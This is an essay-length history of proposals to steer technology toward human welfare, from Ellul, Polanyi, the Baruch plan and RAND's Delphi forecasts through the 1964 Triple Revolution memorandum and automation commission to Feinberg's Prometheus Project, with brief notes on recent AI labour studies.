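# Proposals to Steer Powerful Technologies Toward Human Welfare, from the 1960s to AI

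## What steering technology means and why it seemed urgent in the 1960s

Steering technology means changing which technologies people develop, in what order, how fast or for what use, to serve a chosen goal. Governments have long done some of this piecemeal, by paying for weapons or banning poisons. From the 1960s onward, a number of scientists, officials, workers and philosophers proposed more ambitiously that a society, or even the whole species, should decide what it wanted from technology and then change its course to get it. Every such plan needs a lever, a means of changing what engineers build, which may be money, law, advice, professional norms, bargaining or public agreement. Economists still write about steering. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how to guide innovation so that it raises the demand for labour and creates better-paid jobs.

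All of this assumes that the path of technology depends on choices, and that somebody could choose better than people do now. Serious writers of the period denied both assumptions.

### Two cases against steering

Jacques Ellul, a French historian of law and sociologist, denied that people had much choice over technology. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) uses "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field, that people have arrived at rationally and that work most efficiently at a given stage of development. This includes propaganda and vocational guidance as well as the assembly line. He argued that only one technique is really employable in a given place and time. He also argued that each technique has its own end, and that when somebody tries to use it for an outside purpose, the purpose usually gives way. "It is vanity", he wrote of the technical world, "to pretend it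 can be checked or guided." Philosophers call this kind of view technological determinism.

He had a sharper objection to people who hoped to find new goals for technology. He argued that a goal can govern technical means only if technicians can calculate with it. The search for goals therefore becomes a technical inquiry itself, and it leaves out whatever in human life cannot be treated mathematically.

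Ellul softened the claim in a January 1964 foreword to the American edition. "Fatalism is not involved", he wrote. He was describing a probable development, which could be upset by a general war, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat and resolved to change course. The third possibility is a large concession, since it is roughly what advocates of steering hope for. But he still claimed that society in 1964 did not have even the beginning of a solution, and that factual claim can be checked against cases.

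Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that choices mattered a great deal and that no central body should make them. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) asks the reader to imagine a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, hardly anything fits. If one person directs all the others, the team can do no better than that person could alone. The fastest method is to let everyone work in sight of everyone else, each responding to the last piece that went in. Science advances in the same way, he argued: nobody knows the final picture, so progress comes step by step, and the person best placed to see a step should take it. He compared this with Adam Smith's invisible hand and treated the market as a special case of the same mutual adjustment. He called guiding science toward public welfare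 "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In a line that the scholar Márta Fehér quotes, he said that one can "kill or mutilate" the advance of science but cannot shape it.

Polanyi was writing about science, and his argument loses force when others extend it to technology. Scientists coordinate by seeing one another's results, while companies in a market rely on prices, which carry no information about harm to people outside the sale. In *Technology and Morals*, a working paper written at Berkeley with NASA support, the sociologist Ida Hoos (1968) quotes an American transport official who asked why car makers that employed thousands of scientists and engineers had done so little about safety and so much about colour schemes, engine power and the lighted ashtray. The makers answered that market surveys showed little demand for safety. Independent initiative, working as Polanyi described, had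 led them to design for what buyers would pay for.

### What made the question pressing

In March 1962, about two dozen experts spent a week in Santa Barbara, California, discussing the nature of technology and its significance for human affairs, according to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October.

Nuclear weapons were the most obvious reason for such meetings, and they had already prompted one major attempt at steering. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how, early in 1946, a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, drew up a plan for a committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would hold a world monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy and control the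 facilities, materials and processes needed to make bombs. The plan relied more on ownership and expertise than on inspection because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account, an authority that only policed others would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had picked as negotiator, added them. The plan he presented to the United Nations on 14 June included "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no veto in the Security Council could stop. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed prohibiting the weapons first and discussing enforcement once the ban was in force. Neither side compromised. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote of 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

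Baruch's plan probably failed for deeper reasons than its clause on the veto. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The United States saw the bomb as its answer to Soviet troops in Europe and would not give it up until adequate controls existed.

By the 1960s, other technologies had joined the list. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned pesticides into a public controversy. Hoos reported that motor vehicles produced 60.6 per cent of American air pollution in 1966, or 86 million of 142 million tons, and that Los Angeles physicians had advised some 10,000 patients in a single year to leave because of the air. She also noted that molecular biology had made selective genetics "a distinct possibility". Computers were moving into factories and offices, raising fears of mass unemployment. The federal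 government paid for most American research and development in the 1960s, so officials were already choosing directions for technology, whether or not anyone had asked them to state their goals.

### Forecasting becomes a trade

To choose among directions, planners needed some idea of where each one led. In *The Future of the World*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2018) places the high point of research on the future between 1964 and 1973. She connects it with a new way of thinking about the "long term" as the accumulated consequence of present decisions.

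The best-known early product came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that did much of its work for the American military. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The experts were divided into six panels: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. RAND sent them a series of questionnaires instead of having them meet for discussion. It called this method the Delphi technique and used it because people in open discussion yield to persuasive talkers and to majorities, and dislike retracting what they have said in public.

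Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. The science panel began by listing 49 inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each member estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several time periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member gave an invention an even chance of arriving, then found the group's median and quartiles. In the third round, they told the panel where it agreed and, for some of the disputed inventions, asked members with outlying dates for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared those reasons with everyone and asked for new dates.

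One disputed item was the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. The panel's median date for it moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Some of that shift may have come from panelists learning from one another, but the question's wording and the panel's membership had also changed between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer could only guess at how much those changes contributed.

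They were also open about how imprecise the forecasts were. When the median date for an event lay *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For an event with a median date of 2000, this meant a range from 1988 to 2024.

The panels expected a permanent base on the Moon and automatic translation by 1984, and fusion power, regional control of the weather and a landing on Mars by 2000. They gave 1990 as the median date for a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests. The war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 per cent. Its figure for twenty-five years is 25 per cent in the report's summary but 20 per cent in the main text. The space forecasts were far too bold, while the population forecast for 2000, 5.1 billion, was about a billion too low. Ellul had come across similar predictions by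 scientists in the weekly *L'Express* in 1960, and remarked that they outdid science fiction.

Gordon and Helmer also asked what would happen if people acted, which is more relevant to steering. The war panel thought that the right policies could raise the chance of reaching 1984 without a third world war from 80 or 85 per cent to 95. The automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment, and generally judged the most desirable ones to be the most effective and the most likely to be adopted, so wishful thinking may have influenced its ratings.

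One panellist pointed out that publishing a prediction about human affairs may change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer gave a mathematical answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event once somebody has announced that its probability is *x*. A consistent forecast is a number *x*₀ for which *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀, and if *f* is continuous there is always at least one. Forecasting is therefore not logically circular, even when the announcement affects the outcome. In practice, though, a self-fulfilling prediction can have several consistent forecasts, and a forecaster who picks one to announce also influences whether the event happens.

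### The Collingridge dilemma

Forecasts this uncertain are an awkward basis for early action, but waiting also causes problems. David Collingridge gave this dilemma its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harm, people must know about it while they can still change the technology, but by the time they know enough, other technologies and habits have grown up around it. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", his best-known sentence, which the writer Evgeny Morozov chose for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

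The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) reports in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge used the car as an illustration. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have anticipated smog or the problems with leaded petrol. People did look for harms. According to Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in a House of Lords debate on motor traffic that July described how roadside cottagers suffered from dust on Sunday afternoons, their only holiday. A Royal Commission had suggested altering the structure of the car, treating the roads or regulating speed, all reasonable remedies for dust. By 1966, when the exhaust problem was clear and could be measured in tons, Americans had 73 million registered cars and, by Hoos's figures, more than $210 billion of fixed investment in them.

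Collingridge still thought some control was possible, and he advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility involves trade-offs, and that nobody can judge how much of it is worthwhile without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says is unavailable. The objection seems right against the strict version of the dilemma. Croy himself holds that knowledge comes in degrees, with the effects of an electric car in 1990 far easier to foresee than those of a petrol car in 1908. While knowledge is limited, he would have developers pursue several paths at once and make sure that some of them are easy to reverse.

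The atomic bomb fits the dilemma badly, because its danger was about as clear as such dangers ever are while the technology was still young. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling the bomb between July 1944 and June 1946. The earliest, by the physicist Niels Bohr, came a year before the first test. Control failed anyway, because it required agreement between two governments that did not trust each other.

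### Four questions for every proposal

Knowledge and timing are therefore only part of what a plan for steering has to get right. Plans can be compared on four questions: who decides, toward what goal, by what means, and at what point in the technology's life. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international body of scientists and administrators would have decided. The goal was safety from atomic war, with peaceful atomic energy alongside it. The plan relied on ownership, to which Baruch added punishment. It came within a year of Hiroshima, when one country had the bomb and another was racing to build it. Other plans answer these questions very differently. The official assessment offices of the 1970s, for instance, could only give advice.

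Proposals pass over the question of goals more often than any other, usually with a phrase such as "human welfare". That phrase can mean income, safety, satisfying whatever preferences people have, or changing humanity into something it would now regard as better. A single proposal can shift between these meanings. Korinek and Stiglitz start from jobs and pay, but find that as labour loses economic value, steering should focus more on well-being and less on workers' productivity. Gerald Feinberg, the physicist behind the Prometheus Project of 1969, wanted humanity to decide on its goals before doing anything irreversible.

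The personality drugs on RAND's list show why the definition of welfare matters. Suppose one of them made people content with dull work and low pay. Their incomes would stay the same, but their preferences would be fully satisfied because the drug had changed what they wanted. Someone who hopes to transform humanity might welcome the technique but be appalled by this use of it. Ellul would have seen it as a clear example of people being fitted to their machines.

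## The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 and the federal automation commission

On 22 March 1964, a committee of academics, writers, union officials and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum asking the government to guarantee everyone an income, because the committee expected machines to leave more and more people without work (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the printed version lists thirty-four. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a car worker from Detroit. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, three of the signers prepared the text: W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, Gerald Piel, who published Scientific American, and the economist Robert Theobald.

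"The Triple Revolution" described three revolutions under way at once. Cybernation, the joining of computers to automatic machines, was reducing the need for labour. New weapons could destroy civilisation but could not win wars. And people around the world were demanding full human rights, as Black Americans were in the civil rights movement. The memorandum is mostly about cybernation, but the signers thought the three revolutions made one another harder to deal with. Black Americans were asking for jobs just as jobs were disappearing. Military and space budgets directly employed six to eight million people, so any move toward disarmament would add to unemployment.

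### The argument and its weak step

The case for a guaranteed income runs roughly as follows.

1. Computers and self-regulating machines can produce almost without limit, and they need less human labour as they improve.
2. Most people get the right to consume by holding a job.
3. As machines take over production, more people lose their wages and have to live on unemployment insurance or relief.
4. These people buy less, so firms leave capacity idle and other workers lose their jobs too.
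5. Expanding the economy cannot restore full employment, because the abilities of machines are rising faster than those of many workers.
6. Society should therefore give people an income whether or not they have a job.

An orthodox economist could accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. If people without wages buy too little, the government can cut taxes or spend more until firms hire them again. The argument therefore depends on the claim that these measures would fail, and the evidence for that was weak. The committee pointed out that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It calculated that private industry, by its own efforts, had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. But the American economy went through two recessions in those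 years, and productivity usually rises quickly in a recovery. A shortage of demand explains the figures at least as well as a revolution in production does.

The signers had a better point about hidden unemployment. The official count left out people who had stopped looking for work, and the signers estimated that more than eight million people wanted jobs, about twice the official number.

### What the committee proposed

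The committee proposed giving every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right" in place of the existing patchwork of welfare payments. It did not say how much would be adequate. For the transition, it wanted to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spend at least $2 billion a year on public works and build as many as a million low-cost homes a year. Unions would bargain for people who had lost their jobs to machines as well as for working members. Theobald and Boggs declined to endorse the transition proposals. They expected machines to fill any new conventional jobs, so they thought public works suited the economy that was ending.

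The committee also wanted public planning agencies, under democratic control, to study the effects of cybernation at different rates of innovation. It rejected calls to slow technology down and wanted to encourage cybernation, but it also suggested that government use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation to reduce hardship. This would have given government strong control over the technology, but the signers did not explain which machines a licensing office should hold back, or on what grounds. They mainly wanted to share what the machines produced, whereas workers at the British company Lucas Aerospace would later try to change what their company made.

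### A polite reply and a hostile press

Lee White, an assistant counsel at the White House, replied on 6 April. He thanked Ferry, described Johnson's war on poverty and mentioned that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The committee knew about that plan and had told the President that such measures would probably fall short.

Robert Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, wrote in the conservative journal Modern Age that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had covered the memorandum within about a year. Editorial writers mostly attacked the guaranteed income. The New York Herald Tribune ran the headline "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", and The Wall Street Journal ran "Program For A Frightening Future". Ferry complained that many readers imagined a nation drinking beer and watching television on government cheques. The Witness,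 an Episcopal weekly, was friendlier and printed the text over two issues in May 1964 as *Manifesto on the Triple Revolution*. On the far left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) agreed with the diagnosis but argued that capitalism could not carry out the proposed remedy.

Cunningham himself objected that the signers treated machines as if they were free. He cited an estimate by the economist Yale Brozen that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would cost $2.5 trillion, at a time when manufacturers spent about $15 billion a year on new plant and equipment. At that rate it would take nearly two centuries, even if output never grew. He still saw merit in a guaranteed income for people who were poor and could not work. He preferred the version that the free-market economist Milton Friedman called a negative income tax, under which people with very low incomes receive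 money from the tax office instead of paying it.

The sociologist Daniel Bell wrote the fullest rebuttal, in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He accused the committee of confusing changes in particular industries with changes in the whole economy. Coal miners had lost their jobs largely because customers switched to oil and gas. Federal agencies had adopted computers faster than almost anyone, yet a survey covering 1,325,000 of their employees found that computers had displaced only 1,628 in three years, and that no more than 2 per cent of those had lost their jobs. The government was growing, so it had other work for the rest. Bell blamed unemployment on slow growth under President Eisenhower and favoured public spending on housing, transport, health and education to correct it.

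In a further exchange in The New York Review of Books that November, Bell took up an argument by Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who expected computers to become thinking machines. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, employers will want fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are better at both jobs. People move to the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, which economists call comparative advantage. Total employment depends on demand.

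### The commission's answer

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, amid what McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic". Its fourteen members met for two days a month through 1965 and published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. Howard Bowen, president of the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. The members included Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

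Congress had asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change, predict which workers it would displace over the next ten years, and say how best to channel new technologies toward unmet human needs.

The commission measured the pace of change mainly by output per hour of work. In the private economy, this had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and 3.2 per cent from 1947 to 1965. Outside agriculture, growth rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. The commission also used a study of twenty major innovations, in which the average time from discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after 1945. It concluded that change had sped up, but without a sharp break, and that a sharp break was unlikely in the coming decade.

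It then explained unemployment with some simple accounting. Let *g* be the growth rate of output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the rate at which average working hours are falling. Unemployment falls only if

*g* > *p* + *n* − *h*.

From 1953 to 1960, output grew by 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment rose. An extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. From the end of 1960, output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent.

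Either faster productivity growth or slower output growth will raise unemployment, so the inequality alone cannot show whether machines or weak demand were to blame. The 1964 tax cut provided a better test, because demand rose while technology kept advancing. Unemployment fell, and it fell most among the people whom the Triple Revolution signers thought were becoming unemployable. In 1965 the rate for workers with eight years of schooling or less dropped from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent, while the rate for college graduates barely moved. The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and compared the labour market to a queue, with employers hiring from the front and reaching further back as demand grows. Spending on the Vietnam War complicates the test, as the commission acknowledged, but it too lowered unemployment by raising demand.

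The commission's remedies were closer to the memorandum's than its diagnosis suggests. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public jobs, and it estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with limited skills. It also recommended a floor under family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax. Existing welfare usually took away a dollar of benefit for every dollar a family earned. Under a negative income tax, a family earning *Y* would receive *G* − *tY*, where *G* is the guaranteed minimum and *t* is less than one, so earning more would always raise the family's total income. The commission did not expect work to run out, but it wanted the floor because some people could not work and the country could now afford to support them.

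The labour representatives signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. Reuther and two other union leaders, joined by Bell and the civil rights leader Whitney Young, also called for democratic national economic planning without compulsion. Unions had been divided from the start. Ralph Helstein, president of the packinghouse workers, had signed the memorandum, while Reuther and his colleagues still wanted full employment. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, objected even to a permanent body of citizens to discuss national goals. He thought a free society should leave that to its many competing groups.

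### What happened to employment

Theobald had made the forecast most boldly, writing of rising unemployment that "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result", in an essay quoted in The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment had already fallen to 3.8 per cent when the commission reported. It averaged 3.5 per cent in 1969. "The Triple Revolution" had also said that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially. The rate for non-white workers fell from 9.8 per cent in 1964 to 6.4 per cent in 1969, although that was still about twice the white rate.

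The commission's projections also proved too optimistic. They assumed 3 per cent unemployment and 88.7 million people in work in 1975. About 86 million had jobs that year, but unemployment was 8.5 per cent, after an oil shock and a severe recession. Automation was probably not the cause, since productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1973. The economist Wassily Leontief had identified the main gap in the commission's plan when he reviewed its report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He wrote that the plan relied on government spending and tax cuts to keep demand high but did not address how to stop wages and prices from rising as well. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

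Over the longer run the number of jobs more than doubled, to about 163 million in 2025. There is some support for one of the committee's worries, as the share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from about 97 per cent in 1964 to about 89 per cent in 2025. Women's entry into paid work far outweighed this decline, and economists disagree about how much of it was due to technology.

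The proposed remedies were only partly adopted. In 1969, President Nixon proposed an income floor for families with children. The House passed versions of it twice, but the Senate never did. Federal public service jobs grew to more than 700,000 in 1978, but Congress let the programme end in the early 1980s.

### Leontief's horses

Leontief agreed with many of the commission's recommendations but thought it had avoided the main question. He drew an analogy with horses, which numbered about twenty million in the United States in 1910. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would have found decades of steady growth, but cars, trucks and tractors then took over the horses' work. No amount of spending could have saved their jobs, because machines did the same work more cheaply.

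Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed, because the most an employer would pay for their work fell below the cost of their feed. Machines limit people's wages in the same way. If a machine costs *c* dollars an hour and does a task *k* times as fast as a person, no employer will pay a person more than *c*/*k* dollars an hour for that task. If the machine costs $10 an hour and works five times as fast, the limit is $2. Simon argued that people will move to the tasks where *k* is lowest, but his argument does not establish that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

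In the 1960s machines were expensive, as Brozen's estimate shows, and they could not do many kinds of work at all. The memorandum was therefore wrong about its own time, and wrong that growth could not reduce unemployment. Its claim about jobs and incomes would hold if machines could do nearly everything people are paid to do, at a lower cost. Leontief thought the issue would then be how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, and that minimum income payments could offset workers' losses.

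AI makes that condition easier to imagine. Companies can copy a trained model cheaply, although each copy still needs chips and electricity to run. The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but tentative signs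 that firms were hiring fewer young people.

Bell's advice to look at the whole economy still applies, and by that measure AI had not caused mass unemployment in the period these studies cover. But the studies describe workers alongside earlier and weaker systems than those of late 2026. Steady employment in that period is poor evidence about the effects of machines that can do much more, just as healthy figures for horses in 1907 were a poor guide to their later use.

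## The Prometheus Project: Feinberg's plan for choosing humanity's goals

"The Triple Revolution" and its critics argued about jobs and incomes, and took human beings more or less as they were. Gerald Feinberg, a particle physicist at Columbia University in New York, expected technology to change human beings themselves, and he wanted humanity to decide beforehand what it hoped to become. His plan, the Prometheus Project, left the goal for people to choose, although he had a strong preference himself.

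### From frozen hamsters to human goals

Feinberg (1933–1992) went to the Bronx High School of Science with Steven Weinberg and Sheldon Glashow, who both later won Nobel Prizes, and took his doctorate at Columbia in 1957. A year later he argued that physicists had missed a second kind of neutrino, associated with the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. As McCray recounts in *Physics at the Frozen Fringe* (2015), three of his colleagues confirmed this by experiment in 1962 and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. In 1967 Feinberg published a theory of particles that always travel faster than light. He named them tachyons, and nobody has found one. According to Milburn's *Ahead of Time* (2019), he started thinking about them after reading a science fiction story.

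His interest in what physics might allow extended to medicine. In the Physics Today article *Physics and Life Prolongation*, Feinberg (1966) suggested that doctors might one day freeze dying patients and revive them once a cure existed. He gave the example of a man dying of pneumonia in 1920, some twenty years before penicillin came into use. If anyone had known how to freeze and revive him, doctors in 1966 could have cured him.

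The physics is simple. Let Δ*E* be the energy that a chemical reaction needs to get going, *R* the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature. The rate of the reaction is then proportional to

exp(−Δ*E*/*RT*).

The activation energy, Δ*E*, of a typical biological reaction is 10 or 20 kilocalories per mole. At the lower figure, cooling a body from its normal 310 kelvin to 80 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen, slows the reaction by a factor of about 10²⁰, so one second's worth of metabolism would take about three trillion years.

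Cooling a large animal that far without killing it was harder. Biologists had revived bacteria and yeast after long storage at temperatures as low as −190 °C. They had cooled hamsters to about −2 °C for up to an hour, freezing half the water in their bodies, and about half of the animals recovered and lived a normal lifespan. In another experiment, rats that had learned to find food in a maze spent an hour or two just above freezing, with no heartbeat or detectable brain waves, and still remembered the maze after rewarming. Feinberg thought this result vital, since the point of freezing people would be to preserve their memories and personalities.

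Feinberg used a forecasting rule to extrapolate from a hamster to a human being. He advised readers to assume that people will eventually accomplish everything the known laws of science allow, and many things those laws forbid. He set an upper limit of 200 years for anything people could already imagine. RAND's panels had at least dated each invention separately, but Feinberg's rule gives the same answer for all of them, so it is very little help in judging the prospects of this one.

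Feinberg also relayed a bolder suggestion from Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) made the case for freezing people who had just died. Ettinger reasoned that the dead have nothing to lose, so there was no need to wait for good methods. A few months after Feinberg's article, the Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor. Feinberg died of cancer at 58 and had not arranged to be frozen.

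Feinberg wrote that Physics Today was not the place to begin discussing the social consequences, but some readers did so in their letters about the article, which the magazine ran for three months. McCray describes the letters as measured and largely supportive. Several correspondents asked whether anyone should use freezing, without addressing whether it would work. They worried about overpopulation, food and where to keep the bodies, and one man in Connecticut thought that escaping death would not justify controls on births. Another, Arthur Sowers, accused Feinberg of irresponsibility and argued that whoever originates an idea is morally responsible for its application.

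In *More about longevity*, his reply of March 1967, Feinberg answered the practical worries by estimating the cost. He assumed that preparing a body would cost $5,000 and storing it would cost $50 a year, for a total of $10,000 over a century. If everyone who died were stored for that long, and roughly one person in a hundred died each year, the cost would be $100 a year for every living person, which he put at perhaps 2 per cent of a rich country's output.

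Feinberg rejected Sowers's moral argument. He wrote that leaving the decision to the inventor was "the worst form of technocracy", because a proposal that could affect much of mankind was for all of mankind to decide on "as a group". But mankind had no means of deciding anything as a group. Feinberg ended the letter by saying that nobody could settle such problems conclusively until the human race had decided on its goals. His next book was about how it might choose them.

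### Goals and world-shaking decisions

Doubleday published Feinberg's 215-page book *The Prometheus Project: Mankind's Search for Long-Range Goals* in 1968, but its copyright date is 1969, so later writers give either year. Milburn, a scholar of literature and science, quotes the book at length with page numbers. The physicist Lewis Branscomb, who had just become head of the National Bureau of Standards, quoted other passages in his review, *The need for long-range goals* (Physics Today, November 1969). Together their quotations give the main argument in Feinberg's own words. Branscomb explains more fully than Milburn how the plan would work, but he disliked it and had only a page or so to describe it, so his omission of a detail is weak evidence that Feinberg left it out.

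Feinberg defined a long-range goal as a "desired future state of affairs" that would take many generations of effort to achieve. Settling other stars would qualify, but ending a famine would not, since one generation can do it. Branscomb read the definition as also requiring that people have reason to think the goal will still seem worth pursuing after all that time.

A world-shaking decision is a choice about technology whose effects are very large and irreversible. Feinberg's examples were nuclear technology and the effect of industrial pollution on the climate, and he expected more profound ones to follow. People can make such a decision without noticing, as when a great many people chose to burn coal without choosing to warm the planet. Feinberg feared that humanity had escaped being at the mercy of nature only to become "the victim of blind actions" of its own. He wanted to prevent this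 by setting long-range goals, so that people could judge an irreversible step against them before taking it.

### The case for choosing now

Feinberg's case for starting at once runs roughly as follows.

1. Some coming technologies, among them artificial intelligence, genetic manipulation and greatly extended life, could change human beings irreversibly.
2. People who had changed in this way would have different interests and values.
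3. They would judge the change by their new values, so they would probably not want to reverse it even if they could.
4. Humanity must therefore choose before these technologies arrive.
5. People already understand the natural world well enough to choose well.
6. Humanity should therefore begin choosing its goals now.

The third step is the most original. Feinberg thought a biological change could be irreversible even though later generations might well be able to undo it, because the "new man" would be unlikely to want the old one's attributes back. This is worse than the Collingridge dilemma. People stuck with a harmful technology can still regret it, as Los Angeles residents regretted their smog, but Feinberg's new men would have no regrets, so nobody would be left to press for a remedy.

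This is a good argument against trying a change and then asking people whether they like it. Almost anything that alters people's values could pass that test, including a drug that makes them content with dull work. But the argument does not establish the fourth step, because although altered people would be biased toward their own values, so are people today. Adults rarely want to be children again, but few people would conclude that children should have had the final say on whether to grow up. Feinberg needs a reason to trust the judgment of unaltered people over that of altered ones, which is hard for him to give because he thought that unaltered people had serious faults.

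Feinberg could defend his plan with a more modest claim. If humanity does not choose, the change will still come, as a by-product of what inventors, companies and armies happen to want. A deliberate choice by imperfect people may be better than that. This defence assumes only that some reflection is better than none, so it does not require present-day values to be right.

The argument also depends heavily on its fifth step, Feinberg's claim that scientific understanding had reached the stage where "our choice of goals will not suffer seriously" from gaps in it. Branscomb thought this false. It is partly plausible, because someone can want to end ageing without knowing how cells age. But as Branscomb presents it, the claim covers only knowledge of the natural world. To choose between ways of living, people also need some idea of what each would be like, and Feinberg admitted that they could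 not have this for his most radical goals.

He also had to explain why anyone should spend time on the distant future "when people are starving and the survival of humanity is at stake", in his words. He replied that technology and the spread of the parts of Western culture that had made the West rich would solve most immediate problems fairly soon. He thought birth control, for instance, would probably solve the population crisis. Birth rates did fall in most of the world over the next half-century. But hundreds of millions of people still go hungry and nuclear weapons still threaten everyone, so humanity has not yet had a period free of urgent problems in which to turn to its long-range goals.

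### What humanity might want

Feinberg divided the possible goals into developmental and transcendent ones. Developmental goals seem to extend what people already do and value, such as learning more about nature. Transcendent goals would take people into conditions that nobody has ever experienced. Feinberg thought these were hard even to formulate because of "the lack of models". His example was the proposal that everyone would be much better off with a common consciousness, perhaps through artificial telepathy. People could describe this in words and might even build it, but would still find it very difficult to feel what such a life would be like.

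Feinberg suggested that the two kinds of goal might be successive stages, with humanity first developing what it has and then moving beyond it. He added that the stages might not happen in that order, and that it might not be the right order. If he was right, people cannot count on a long period of ordinary improvement to prepare for the stranger changes.

Feinberg envisioned extending consciousness over a few centuries, which he thought was long enough for institutions to adapt. He wrote that at its "logical limit", consciousness would become coextensive with the universe. People could start thinking soon about what sort of society would go with extended consciousness, including how to change criminal law, which assumes that each defendant has a separate mind.

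Feinberg's own preference grew out of what he called the most serious fault in the human condition, its finitude. People lack the power to do much of what they want, and they know they are going to die. He proposed steps toward "indefinite life and youth", and wanted to eliminate death for everyone who did not desire it. But he thought this would solve only part of the problem, since people who lived forever would still be limited in what they could accomplish. Overcoming those limits would require further reconstruction of human beings. He called this "changing man" and thought it was possible because human nature was not fixed.

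In a passage that Branscomb quotes, Feinberg wrote that the conscious mind despairs so deeply when it recognises its own limits that man cannot find lasting contentment "in his present form or anything like it". He therefore favoured turning human beings into something very different, though he said he did not know how far others would agree.

Milburn argues that the Project was less open than this sounds, because in his reading the discussion about whether to re-engineer humanity leads to the conclusion that humanity must be re-engineered. That goes further than the passages he quotes from Feinberg, which are conditional ("if this road is chosen", "if mankind is transformed"). Still, Milburn has a point about influence. Somebody has to give hundreds of millions of people a first list of goals to discuss, and a list by Feinberg would have put immortality and shared minds near the top.

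Feinberg recommended science fiction as a source of ideas. He thought it unfortunate that few people had taken these writings seriously, since they were "a fertile source of suggestions for goals" and often revealed unexpected implications. Among others he cited Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which follows humanity through a long series of successor species, and A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, about telepathic mutants whom ordinary people hunt down. The recommendation makes sense, because if transcendent goals are hard to judge for lack of models, a careful novel is about the nearest thing to one. But novelists pick futures that make good stories, and the ones Feinberg cited were American, British or Canadian men, so their books could suggest goals but are no guide to which ones humanity wants.

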